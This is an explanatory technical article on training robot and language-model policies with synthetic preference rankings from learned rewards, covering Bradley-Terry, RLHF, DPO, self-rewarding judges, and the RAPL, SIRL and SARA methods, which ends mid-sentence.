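# Synthetic preference rankings from a learned reward, and the risks of training on self-generated feedback

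## Rewards learned from preferences, and where synthetic rankings come in

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a system toward goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down. A person compares examples of the system's behavior, a program fits a scoring function to those comparisons, and further training pushes the system toward behavior that scores higher. Developers of language models use these methods routinely, and robotics researchers have adapted them for machines that grasp and move objects. Human comparisons are slow to collect, so researchers often use a model to produce more. A comparison made by a model instead of a person is called a synthetic ranking.

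*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up a bag of chips by imitating recordings of many different operators. The arm often squeezes the middle of the bag, which can crush the chips, but its user wants it to hold the bag by the edges. Both grasps lift the bag, so a record of successes and failures can't distinguish them. Writing this preference as a formula would require defining, from camera images, where the edge of a crumpled bag is and how much squeezing is too much. But the user can watch two videos and immediately say which is better.

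The *policy* is the model whose behavior the training changes. Here it turns camera images into arm movements, and in a language model it turns a prompt into an answer. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy, such as a video of one grasp or one written answer. A *reward* is a function that gives each rollout a score. The *true reward* is the score the user would give, which nobody can observe directly, and the *learned reward* is the function a program fits to match it. *Features* are the internal description of a rollout that the reward uses to compute its score. For the chips, good features would track where the gripper touches the bag and ignore the color of the table. A *human ranking* is a person's statement of which of two or more rollouts is better.

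In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought learning from human comparisons to deep neural networks. They argued that a hand-written reward for a robot task, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, often produces behavior that scores well without satisfying anyone. Demonstrations do not always help either, since a person may be unable to control a body with many joints and a non-human shape. So they showed people pairs of short clips and asked which they preferred. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

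### From comparisons to scores

A ranking says which rollout is better and nothing about by how much. To recover scores from rankings, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers rollout $i$ to rollout $j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R_i - R_j))}$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards of the two rollouts. Suppose the edge grasp has a reward of 2 and the middle grasp a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the user should pick the edge grasp in about 73 of 100 comparisons. With a difference of 3, the user should pick it in about 95, and with no difference, in 50. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

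The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so a learned reward has no natural zero, and a single score cannot show whether a grasp is good enough for the user. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, which overstates their reliability. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, whatever the clips show, so the predicted probability can never rise above 95%.

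Fitting the reward then becomes an ordinary classification problem. For each human ranking, the program computes the probability that the current learned reward gives to the person's choice, and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. The loss is about 0.31 if the learned reward puts the preferred grasp 1 point ahead, and about 1.31 if it puts that grasp 1 point behind. Adjusting the reward to reduce the total loss over all rankings raises the scores of preferred rollouts and lowers those of rejected ones. The Plackett-Luce model generalizes this method to rankings of three or more rollouts.

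### Two ways to train on rankings

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward to it, and then optimize the model by sampling its outputs and scoring them with that reward. The last step usually maximizes

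$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The first term is the average learned reward. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the frozen copy's, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily it weighs. The penalty does real work. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of rollouts that people ranked, and a policy with no tether can wander off to where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

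Reinforcement learning requires the policy to make many attempts at a task. These are easy to run for text, but a robot needs a good simulator or many hours on hardware. Tian and colleagues note that accurate simulators are often impractical, for instance when the object deforms. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) likewise identifies the dependence on reward modeling and reinforcement learning as what limits RLHF in robotics.

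Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids the trial and error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and used a known fact about its solution: the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

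The extra term is hard to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

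In this formula, $y_w$ is the output that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. For a robot, $x$ is the starting camera view and the two outputs are sequences of movements. The first fraction is the winner's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and the second is the same ratio for the loser. Their logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, serve as the two rewards. A larger $\beta$ lets a smaller shift in probability account for a ranking, so the policy stays closer to where it began. The function $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns the difference between the rewards into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the ranked pairs.

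At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the predicted probability rises only to about 0.53 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pushing the winner's and loser's probabilities further apart can therefore still reduce the loss substantially.

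Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. But if a pair is mislabeled and the policy already ranks its two rollouts correctly, that ranking counts as badly wrong and the pair gets extra weight.

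DPO removes the separate reward and the reinforcement learning. It still needs ranked pairs, and quite a lot of them.

### What a human ranking costs

Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 human rankings for one task on a real robot took about one day, or more than two minutes per ranking over an eight-hour day. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to compare clips of 1 to 2 seconds, so 700 comparisons for a simulated robot took less than an hour. Presumably most of the extra time on the real robot is spent on the hardware rather than on judging, because someone has to reset the table, run the arm and record the result before there is anything to compare. The rankings also reflect only one task and one person's preferences, so a new task or a user with different preferences requires new rankings.

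In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) still describe human labeling as a major bottleneck for robot control.

With language models, rollouts are nearly free to generate, and the expense is in evaluating them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of human and machine feedback, estimated the cost of a label at 67 cents from a human and 6 cents from a language model, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a machine preference at less than one cent.

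Synthetic preference labels cost less than human ones, but they also have different errors. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as low in noise and high in bias. A tired annotator's occasional wrong clicks are random, so they average out with enough data. A model that favors long answers errs systematically, so collecting more of its labels doesn't correct the error. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), formalizes the substitution by replacing the human probability of preferring one answer to another with a proxy probability. It then matters how closely the proxy matches human preferences and how its bias carries over into any model trained on it.

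### Four arrangements

Nothing in the DPO loss depends on who ranked the pairs. A learned reward can rank two new rollouts simply by scoring both and declaring the higher one the winner, and a language model can do it by grading its own answers. Whatever assigns the synthetic rankings is the *judge*. (Experiments in simulation often use a "simulated human" that ranks by a known true reward. Those labels stand in for the person, and they are not synthetic rankings in the present sense.)

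What happens to the judge's mistakes depends on what the training updates.

| Arrangement | What training updates | Can an error return to the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A fixed learned reward ranks one batch of rollouts, and the policy trains on it once | The policy, once | No. The policy can absorb the error, but the judge stays as it was |
| (b) The same fixed reward ranks new rollouts from the current policy, round after round | The policy, every round | No, but the policy can move toward rollouts that the judge scores wrongly |
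| (c) The learned reward trains on its own rankings | The learned reward, and usually a policy alongside or afterward | Yes. A wrong ranking becomes training data for the model that made it |
| (d) One model is both policy and judge | One shared set of parameters | Yes. Every update to the policy also changes the judge |

Tian and colleagues' robot experiments follow arrangement (a). Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses 20 human rankings to find the features the user cares about, builds a reward on those features, and uses it to produce 200 synthetic rankings for a single stage of DPO. Luu and colleagues also rank one collection of robot rollouts with a fixed judge, but their judge uses no human rankings. It scores each stretch of a rollout by how far it advances through the steps of an expert demonstration. When there are several demonstrations, the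 judge keeps the best match. If they included both ways of grasping a bag, either way could get the top score, so the user's preference would have to be expressed through the choice of demonstrations.

Arrangement (b) is common for language models, where it is called iterative DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a version in which the developer obtains a reward once, before the loop begins. In each round, the current policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward scores them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. The rankings therefore reflect the policy's current behavior, whereas a fixed dataset becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat one-batch DPO in its language-model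 comparisons, though it requires repeatedly generating and labeling answers. Ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward is close to arrangement (b) with very short rounds, except that it uses the scores directly instead of turning them into rankings.

Under arrangement (c), the judge is trained on its own rankings. *SURF* (2022) introduced a method of this type for reinforcement learning from preferences: the reward model predicts which of two unlabeled clips a person would prefer, then trains on that prediction as though a person had made it. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applied the idea to rewards for language models. According to the paper, training on every such label leaves the model's performance unchanged, so the method keeps only the labels predicted with confidence. *PerSPL* (2026) alternates between fitting the reward model and replacing the labels,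 but resets the reward model to random values before each new round. An old mistake can then survive only in the labels, though the reward model can still relearn it from them.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed arrangement (d) partly because a separate, frozen reward cannot improve as the policy improves. But a judge that keeps updating can also get worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of a language model's labels. The damage grew over later rounds when the judge kept updating, and grew much less when they froze it.

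The term "self-improving" can be misleading. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any system whose loop runs without continuing human supervision, even when a separate reward model does the scoring. This definition covers both (b) and (d), although training the policy changes the judge only in (d).

Christiano and colleagues' original system fits none of the four. Their reward changed throughout training, as in (c), but in response to new human comparisons of the policy's latest behavior. They found that collecting the comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A developer who lets a model do the ranking gives up some or all of this protection.

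## Learning a reward from the features a person cares about

A program computes a reward from camera images in two steps. It reduces each image to a short list of features, then turns the features into a score. Christiano and colleagues trained a single network to turn a clip into a score, so every human ranking adjusted both steps. RAPL separates the steps, using all the human rankings to learn the features and a fixed formula to compute the score. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAPL in simulation, a year before the team reported on a real robot arm.

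Fixing the reward formula in advance reduces the number of rankings a person must provide. In the experiments, a network that had to learn from images both what matters and how much it matters needed more rankings than anyone could reasonably ask of an end user. The formula comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from demonstrations of someone pursuing it. Work in that field often scores a robot by how closely the features of its behavior match those of an expert's behavior. With the formula fixed, the network only has to learn which features to match.

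The features come from a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. For most of the simulations, Tian and colleagues took an encoder already trained to classify photographs, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer on the rankings. Each of the 32 numbers is a weighted sum of things the encoder already detects. This leaves little to learn, but no number of rankings can recover a detail the encoder doesn't detect, such as a dent in a bag of chips.

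### From a ranking to a distance

Before anyone can adjust the features toward a person's own, there has to be some way to tell whether the two agree. Tian and colleagues borrow a definition from cognitive science. Show someone three videos and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. Her answers over every possible triplet describe how she sees the task, and she never has to name a feature. An encoder $\phi$ also implies an answer for each triplet, because it turns a video $\mathbf{o}$ into a sequence of feature vectors $\phi(\mathbf{o})$, and the program can measure the distance between two sequences. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between videos $i$ and $j$. Video $j$ counts as more like video $i$ than video $k$ is when

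$$d_{ij} < d_{ik}$$

*Aligned features* are features for which these answers agree with the person's, so that rollouts she regards as similar lie close together.

Nobody can collect every triplet, so RAPL works from a sample. It also never asks about likeness. The person ranks three videos by preference, and the program reads the ranking $i \succ j \succ k$ as "$j$ is more like $i$ than $k$ is". It gives that statement the probability

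$$P = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\exp(-d_{ij}) + \exp(-d_{ik})}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with closeness to the best video in place of the reward. Suppose the top two videos show edge grasps filmed in different light, and the bottom one shows a squeeze of the middle. An encoder sensitive to lighting might put the two edge grasps 0.5 apart and the squeeze only 0.3 from the best video. The probability is then 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.6, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Repeated over all the triplets, this makes the distances depend less on the light and more on the grip.

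Given a ranking of three videos, it is an assumption that the best is more like the middle one than the worst one. This always holds if similarity means closeness in score, because the middle video's score is closer to the best video's score than the worst video's is. Tian and colleagues do describe their notion of similarity as preference-based. But videos can be equally good, or equally bad, for different reasons.

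One preference that Tian and colleagues later used shows the difficulty. The user wants the robot to pick up a fork by the handle, not the tines, and to place it gently instead of dropping it. Suppose she minds a drop more than a grip on the tines, and ranks three videos from best to worst: (tines, gentle), (handle, dropped), (tines, dropped). RAPL then treats (handle, dropped) as more similar to (tines, gentle) than (tines, dropped) is. But (handle, dropped) differs from the best video in both grip and placement, while (tines, dropped) differs only in placement. However heavily the encoder weighs each feature, the two differences together can't add up to less than the difference in placement alone. The encoder therefore can't fit her ranking while it keeps the features separate, and has to merge them into one overall measure of badness.

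That may do no harm for this user, because the reward should ultimately produce a single scale of goodness. But the merged scale has her own trade-off built into it, so someone who minded the tines more than the drop would have to rank videos again.

The distances also lose the direction of the ranking. A space that lines the videos up from worst to best has the same distances as its mirror image, so the aligned features alone cannot show which end the user prefers. The program has to get that information from somewhere else.

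### Matching the frames of two videos

Tian and colleagues compute the distance $d$ between two videos using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Comparing the videos frame by frame would be too strict, since the arm may reach the bag slightly earlier in one of them. The program gives every frame in a video equal weight, then moves all the weight from the first video's frames to the second's until each frame there has received its full weight. It chooses the moves that minimize the total of the weight moved between each pair of frames, multiplied by the cosine distance between their feature vectors. The cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

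In an example three-frame rollout, the arm approaches the bag, squeezes the middle and lifts. In the comparison video, which shows the behavior the user wants, the arm approaches, grips the edge and lifts. The costs here are invented.

| Rollout | Preferred video: approach | Preferred video: edge grip | Preferred video: lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle squeeze | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
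| Lift | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each frame has a weight of 1/3, so the distance between the videos is the lowest average difference over all ways of pairing their frames. The rollout's squeeze frame is closest to the preferred video's approach frame, with a difference of 0.5, but pairing them would leave the rollout's approach frame with a worse match. Pairing approach with approach, squeeze with edge grip and lift with lift gives an average of (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.43. Swapping the partners of the approach and the squeeze gives 0.50, and the other four pairings give even higher averages. The distance is therefore 0.43. If the arm had gripped the edge, all three differences might have been 0.1, for a distance of 0.10.

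In general,

$$d_{ij} = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c\left(\phi(o_i^t), \phi(o_j^{t'})\right)\mu_{t,t'}$$

where $c$ is the cost of matching two frames and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight that moves from frame $t$ to frame $t'$. With $T$ frames in each video, every row and every column of $\mu$ adds up to $1/T$. (Tian and colleagues print this distance with a minus sign in front, evidently a slip, because the fit would then push the preferred videos apart.) Exact solutions are slow to compute for long videos, so in practice the program uses an approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads each frame's weight a little over several partners.

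The same matching supplies the reward. Call the preferred video $\mathbf{o}_+$ and the cheapest matching $\mu^*$. Frame $t$ of the rollout then receives

$$r(o^t) = -\sum_{t'} c\left(\phi(o^t), \phi(o_+^{t'})\right)\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

In the example, the approach gets about −0.03, the squeeze −0.27 and the lift −0.13, which add up to −0.43, the negative of the distance. The largest penalty comes when the arm squeezes the bag, and this gives reinforcement learning far more information than a single judgment at the end.

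Unlike the rewards in the previous section, this one has a natural zero, which means a perfect match with the preferred video. Zero is also the highest possible score, so a rollout that improved on the demonstration would score no higher than an exact copy of it, and usually lower.

The preferred video supplies the missing direction, and a person has to provide it in addition to the rankings. In the simulations, Tian and colleagues used ten expert demonstrations and matched each rollout to the closest one. Their appendix describes these as preferred videos from the collection used for the rankings, so this step may require little extra recording. But someone still has to decide which videos are good enough to imitate, because a ranking only compares videos with each other and would put the best of three bad grasps first.

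### The order of the frames

Optimal transport in this form ignores the order of steps. If the edge grasp is played backward, so that the arm lowers the bag, lets go and retreats, the rows of the cost table change places but the lowest total stays the same. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The demonstrator stays in one position for two steps and then moves to another. A robot that moves to the second position immediately and then returns visits each position as often as the demonstrator did, so the transport reward cannot distinguish the two.

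They made the cost of a match depend on a short run of frames instead of a single frame, and let a frame match only those at about the same time in the other video. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with two demonstration videos each, policies trained on this reward succeeded 61% of the time on average, against 28% to 36% for three earlier transport rewards. The gain was uneven. On a task of pushing something with a stick, the success rate was 98%, against 49% for the best earlier reward, but on the plain pushing task it was 8%, against 17%.

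The time window works only if the robot moves at roughly the demonstrator's speed. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, studied demonstrations that break this assumption, such as when the expert pauses for a long time before picking up a tool. They show that a slow policy that never reaches the later steps can then outscore one that finishes the task. Dynamic time warping, an older technique, enforces the order of the steps without a fixed window, but it lets a robot wait at an intermediate step until the last few frames and still collect a high reward.

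Their own reward, ORCA, treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates the probability that the robot has covered the subgoals in order:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\left\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\right\}$$

$P_{t,j}$ is high when the robot's frame at time $t$ looks like subgoal $j$, and $C_{t,j}$ is the estimated coverage of subgoals 1 to $j$ by that time. The reward at time $t$ is the coverage of all subgoals before the last, multiplied by the frame's resemblance to the last. Suppose the subgoals are grasping a tool and then pushing a bottle with it, and $P$ is 0.9 when the robot is at a subgoal and 0.1 otherwise. A robot that grasps and then pushes gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at the first step and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the second. A robot that pushes first gets 0.09 at both steps. Plain transport would give the two robots equal totals.

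On ten Meta-World tasks with mistimed demonstrations, ORCA achieved an average return of 0.50 relative to the expert, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. Huey and colleagues had to train the policy first on a reward that assumes matching speeds, because a policy trained with ORCA alone could end up covering most subgoals well but neglecting a few vital ones.

They list RAPL among the methods with this flaw, and mathematically they are right. It is less clear how much the flaw harms RAPL in practice, because both groups ran their comparisons with off-the-shelf encoders and neither tested features fitted to a particular user. Tian and colleagues found that, with aligned features, the matching between an expert video and a preferred one ran almost exactly along the diagonal, first frame to first frame and last to last, though the formula didn't require it. Presumably this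 happens whenever each stage of a task looks different from the others. Order hardly matters to a preference about where to hold a bag, but plain transport would be a poor choice for a preference about the sequence in which a robot assembles a machine.

Fu and colleagues point out that the reward for a frame depends on the whole rollout, because a different ending can change what an early frame is matched with. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, which may make reinforcement learning less stable. This matters less when the program only compares the total rewards of two finished rollouts.

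### Results with a simulated person

In the simulations, a formula takes the place of the person. For the *grouping* task, a Franka robot arm has to push two objects to a goal region, and the imaginary user wants them to travel together and not one at a time. The true reward is

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances from the goal and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their positions. The program draws triplets of videos at random and ranks them by $r^*$. A harder task, *clutter*, adds four cubes and distracting colors, and the user cares only about the two rectangular blocks.

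Tian and colleagues trained RAPL and direct reward prediction, in which one network learns features and score together, on the same 150 ranked triplets. They also applied the transport formula to several encoders trained without rankings, including R3M, which was trained on videos of people's daily activities, and MVP, which was trained to fill in masked parts of video frames. For each of 100 videos, they computed the rank correlation between each reward and the true reward over the course of the video. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order, and 0 means none.

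| Method | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport with MVP, further trained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport with MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Transport with the photograph classifier | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport with R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

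The photograph classifier is the most informative comparison because RAPL started from that encoder. Both rewards use the same formula, so the fitted last layer accounts for the whole difference between the classifier's lack of correlation and RAPL's correlation of about 0.6. The demonstrations cannot explain the difference, since every transport reward used the same ten expert videos.

The gap widened when they trained policies. With RAPL's reward, the arm succeeded in about 70% of grouping attempts and about 65% in clutter, roughly the same as with the true reward. With the other methods' rewards, it barely exceeded 10% in the same amount of training. All the policies received the exact positions of the arm and objects instead of images, so only the rewards differed.

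It is a little surprising that direct prediction did so badly, since it used the same rankings and a similar objective. The number of adjustable layers doesn't explain the gap, because Tian and colleagues adjusted only the last layer in both methods. They also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the features, and found that direct prediction relied on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal. Doubling the rankings to 300 made direct prediction rely slightly more on the objects and improved its policy, but it still did much worse than RAPL with 150. But in a simpler two-dimensional world, direct prediction was competitive with RAPL, so its disadvantage seems to grow with the number of irrelevant things in the image.

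Another comparison method, temporal cycle-consistency, learns from 500 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is in an image. It does well when the user cares only about progress, and RAPL matched its final success in that case. But it also rewards a robot for pushing one object to the goal without the others, because the scene then looks closer to finished.

RAPL's success rate on the grouping task fell slowly at first as Tian and colleagues removed rankings, from about 70% with 150 triplets to 65% with 100 and 58% with 50, then dropped to 45% with 25. Going from 25 to 50 triplets added 13 percentage points, while going from 100 to 150 added only 5, so the first few dozen rankings matter most for a user with little patience.

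The features also carried over to another robot. The last column of the table uses rankings of Franka videos to score a Kuka, an arm of a different make. The correlation dropped from 0.59 to 0.47, but Tian and colleagues still trained the Kuka about as well as they did with the true reward. In the two-dimensional world, a longer stick trained with features learned from a short stick pushed objects with about 80% success, compared with about 60% for the short stick, which would be very unlikely if the reward were tied to the short stick's appearance.

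These numbers are limited evidence about a real user, because the simulated person ranks by a formula and never gets bored, misses a detail or changes her mind. The videos were also spread roughly evenly across levels of true reward, which is possible only if one already knows the true reward, whereas a real robot with a bad habit might produce mostly bad videos.

The correlations track the reward from frame to frame within a video. They do not measure *label accuracy*, the share of synthetic rankings that agree with the person's own. A reward could track changes within each video well and still rank two whole videos in the wrong order, or track those changes poorly and rank the videos correctly. The policy results are stronger evidence that the total rewards for whole videos were useful. Tian and colleagues later fitted the features to 20 rankings per task from a real person, fewer than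 in any of these simulations.

### Asking about likeness directly

RAPL infers likeness from preference. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask about it. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. The program then adjusts the features to reduce the loss

$$\max\left(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\right)$$

where $A$ and $P$ are the two similar movements and $N$ is the odd one out. The loss reaches zero once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Since the person never said which of the similar pair should serve as the reference, the program adds the same loss with $A$ and $P$ exchanged.

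Once the features are learned, the person compares pairs of movements by preference, and a network on top of the features learns a reward from these answers. SIRL therefore needs two kinds of answers, whereas RAPL needs one kind and some good videos. The advantage is that SIRL's features don't depend on what anyone wants on a given day. The same person may want a robot to carry her favorite mug low over the table one day, in case it slips, and high above a steaming dish another day. Height matters in both cases, with opposite signs, and features that keep height separate can support both rewards.

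In the fork example, nobody would pick (tines, gentle) and (handle, dropped) as the similar pair, so SIRL avoids the false conclusion that RAPL draws from the ranking. But the user has to decide whether (tines, dropped) is more like (tines, gentle) or (handle, dropped), which depends on whether the grip or the drop matters more. Some participants in Bobu and colleagues' user study reported trouble with this kind of choice. Asking about similarity reduces the influence of preferences, but perhaps doesn't remove it.

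Learning features this way also takes many similarity questions. Bobu and colleagues simulated a Jaco robot arm whose user cared about four features, including its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. With 100 similarity questions, rewards built on the learned features predicted preferences no better than chance. With 1,000, they did better than every alternative. One alternative learned the features from preference questions instead. It often did worse than a network with random weights, because its features had picked up incidental details of one set of preferences that made them less useful for predicting new ones.

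That result is a reason to doubt that RAPL's features can be reused for a second user, but the two methods differ too much for it to be conclusive. RAPL builds on a pre-trained encoder and fits distances between camera videos, while the Jaco experiments gave the network exact joint and object positions.

In the user study, ten people, most with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. From the pooled similarity answers, SIRL learned features that predicted the intended ones about twice as well as a random network's features did. When Bobu and colleagues left out one person's similarity answers, the features worked almost as well for that person, so a group can share the work of answering these questions. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on their viewing angle.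 The researchers had also told everyone beforehand which two features were of interest, and they concede that this almost "engineered" what people had in mind.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* turns RAPL's division of labor around.

The 2026 paper describes an encoder that is trained on the unlabeled movements of robots serving many users and then frozen. Human labels are used only to train the scoring networks, one for each cluster of users. The paper argues that a single user's labels are too few and too unreliable to shape the features, while unlabeled recordings are plentiful. It also acknowledges the obvious difficulty that unlabeled data doesn't show which features to keep. The encoders in RAPL's table that were trained without rankings failed badly, but they had no fitted scoring network, so their failure doesn't refute this approach.

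### Similarity to everything the person preferred

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that starts from a person's ordinary comparisons of two movements, 100 to 500 of them per task. SARA puts every winner into a preferred set and every loser into a non-preferred set, and discards the record of which movement was preferred to which.

One network turns each movement into a vector. Another network splits each set at random into two halves and condenses each half into a single vector. Training pulls the two preferred halves together, does the same for the non-preferred halves, and pushes preferred and non-preferred apart. Because the split changes in every round, the networks cannot simply memorize particular pairings. Afterward, the program condenses the whole preferred set into one vector $z_p^*$, and the reward at time $t$ is

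$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

where $z_t$ is the vector for the movement up to that time. The preferred set thus takes the place of RAPL's expert video, and nobody has to choose a demonstration. The first network also receives the time of each step, so a movement played backward need not get the same score.

SARA loses information by ignoring which movements were compared with each other. A mediocre movement enters the preferred set if it was compared with a terrible one, and a good movement enters the other set if it was compared with an excellent one. But ignoring the pairs also makes SARA more tolerant of mistaken answers. A wrong answer in a Bradley-Terry fit pushes the reward in exactly the wrong direction for that pair, whereas in SARA it adds one odd movement to a large set, where it has little in common with the rest.

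Rajaram and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 40% of the labels in existing human datasets for simulated control tasks. On one task with a hopping robot, SARA's return fell from 85 to 83 when a fifth of the labels were flipped, while the return of Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry method, fell from 74 to 50. SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate and lost in the other 8. At 40% error, SARA also did worse, and it came last on one kitchen task.

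SARA's rewards also correlated better with the true reward, but the correlation was 0.84 on a walking task using the original labels and only 0.06 on the kitchen task just mentioned. A better correlation did not guarantee a better policy. On another hopping task with the original labels, SARA's correlation was 0.55 and Preference Transformer's was −0.09, yet Preference Transformer produced the higher return, 90 against 80. Rajaram and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry rewards do well when the labels are good, and recommend SARA when the annotators are not experts.

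SARA works from recorded positions and actions, so these results don't show whether it could compete with RAPL on camera images. They do bear on robustness to noisy feedback, which RAPL's simulations left open and Tian and colleagues listed as future work. A method that learns from very few rankings has few others to average out a careless one. If a user gives only 20, each makes up 5% of the encoder's data on her preferences.

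## Generating synthetic rankings and training the policy on them

Once the program has the aligned features and a preferred video, it can score any recording of the robot, and the user has nothing more to do until the new policy is ready for testing. Tian and colleagues turn these scores into training pairs for DPO. The simplest way to do so is:

1. Set up a scene, such as a bag of chips lying on the table, and record the starting camera view $x$.
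2. Run the policy $m$ times from that scene and film each run.
3. Score each video with the learned reward, adding up the rewards of its frames.
4. Put the $m$ videos in order of score. Any two of them make one training pair, with the higher-scoring rollout as the winner, so the scene gives $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.
5. Repeat for $n$ scenes and pool the pairs.
6. Train the policy on the pool with the DPO loss, keeping a frozen copy of the starting policy as the reference.

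Step 2 is useful only if the policy can produce different behaviors from the same starting point. Tian and colleagues used a Diffusion Policy, a network that begins with random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of movements. Different random numbers can lead to different grasps of the same bag.

Both rollouts in a pair come from the same scene, because the term in the DPO derivation that depends only on $x$ cancels only if both rollouts have the same $x$. Comparing rollouts from different scenes would also partly measure the scenes instead of the policy. For example, a bag standing upright may be easier to hold by the edge than one lying flat.

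Step 6 has a complication, because DPO uses the probability of each sequence of movements and a diffusion policy doesn't directly provide one. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, write out a substitute for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The program mixes random noise into a recorded sequence, has the policy predict the direction between the noise and the clean movements, and measures the squared error $e$. The error tends to be small for movements the policy is likely to make. The loss is then

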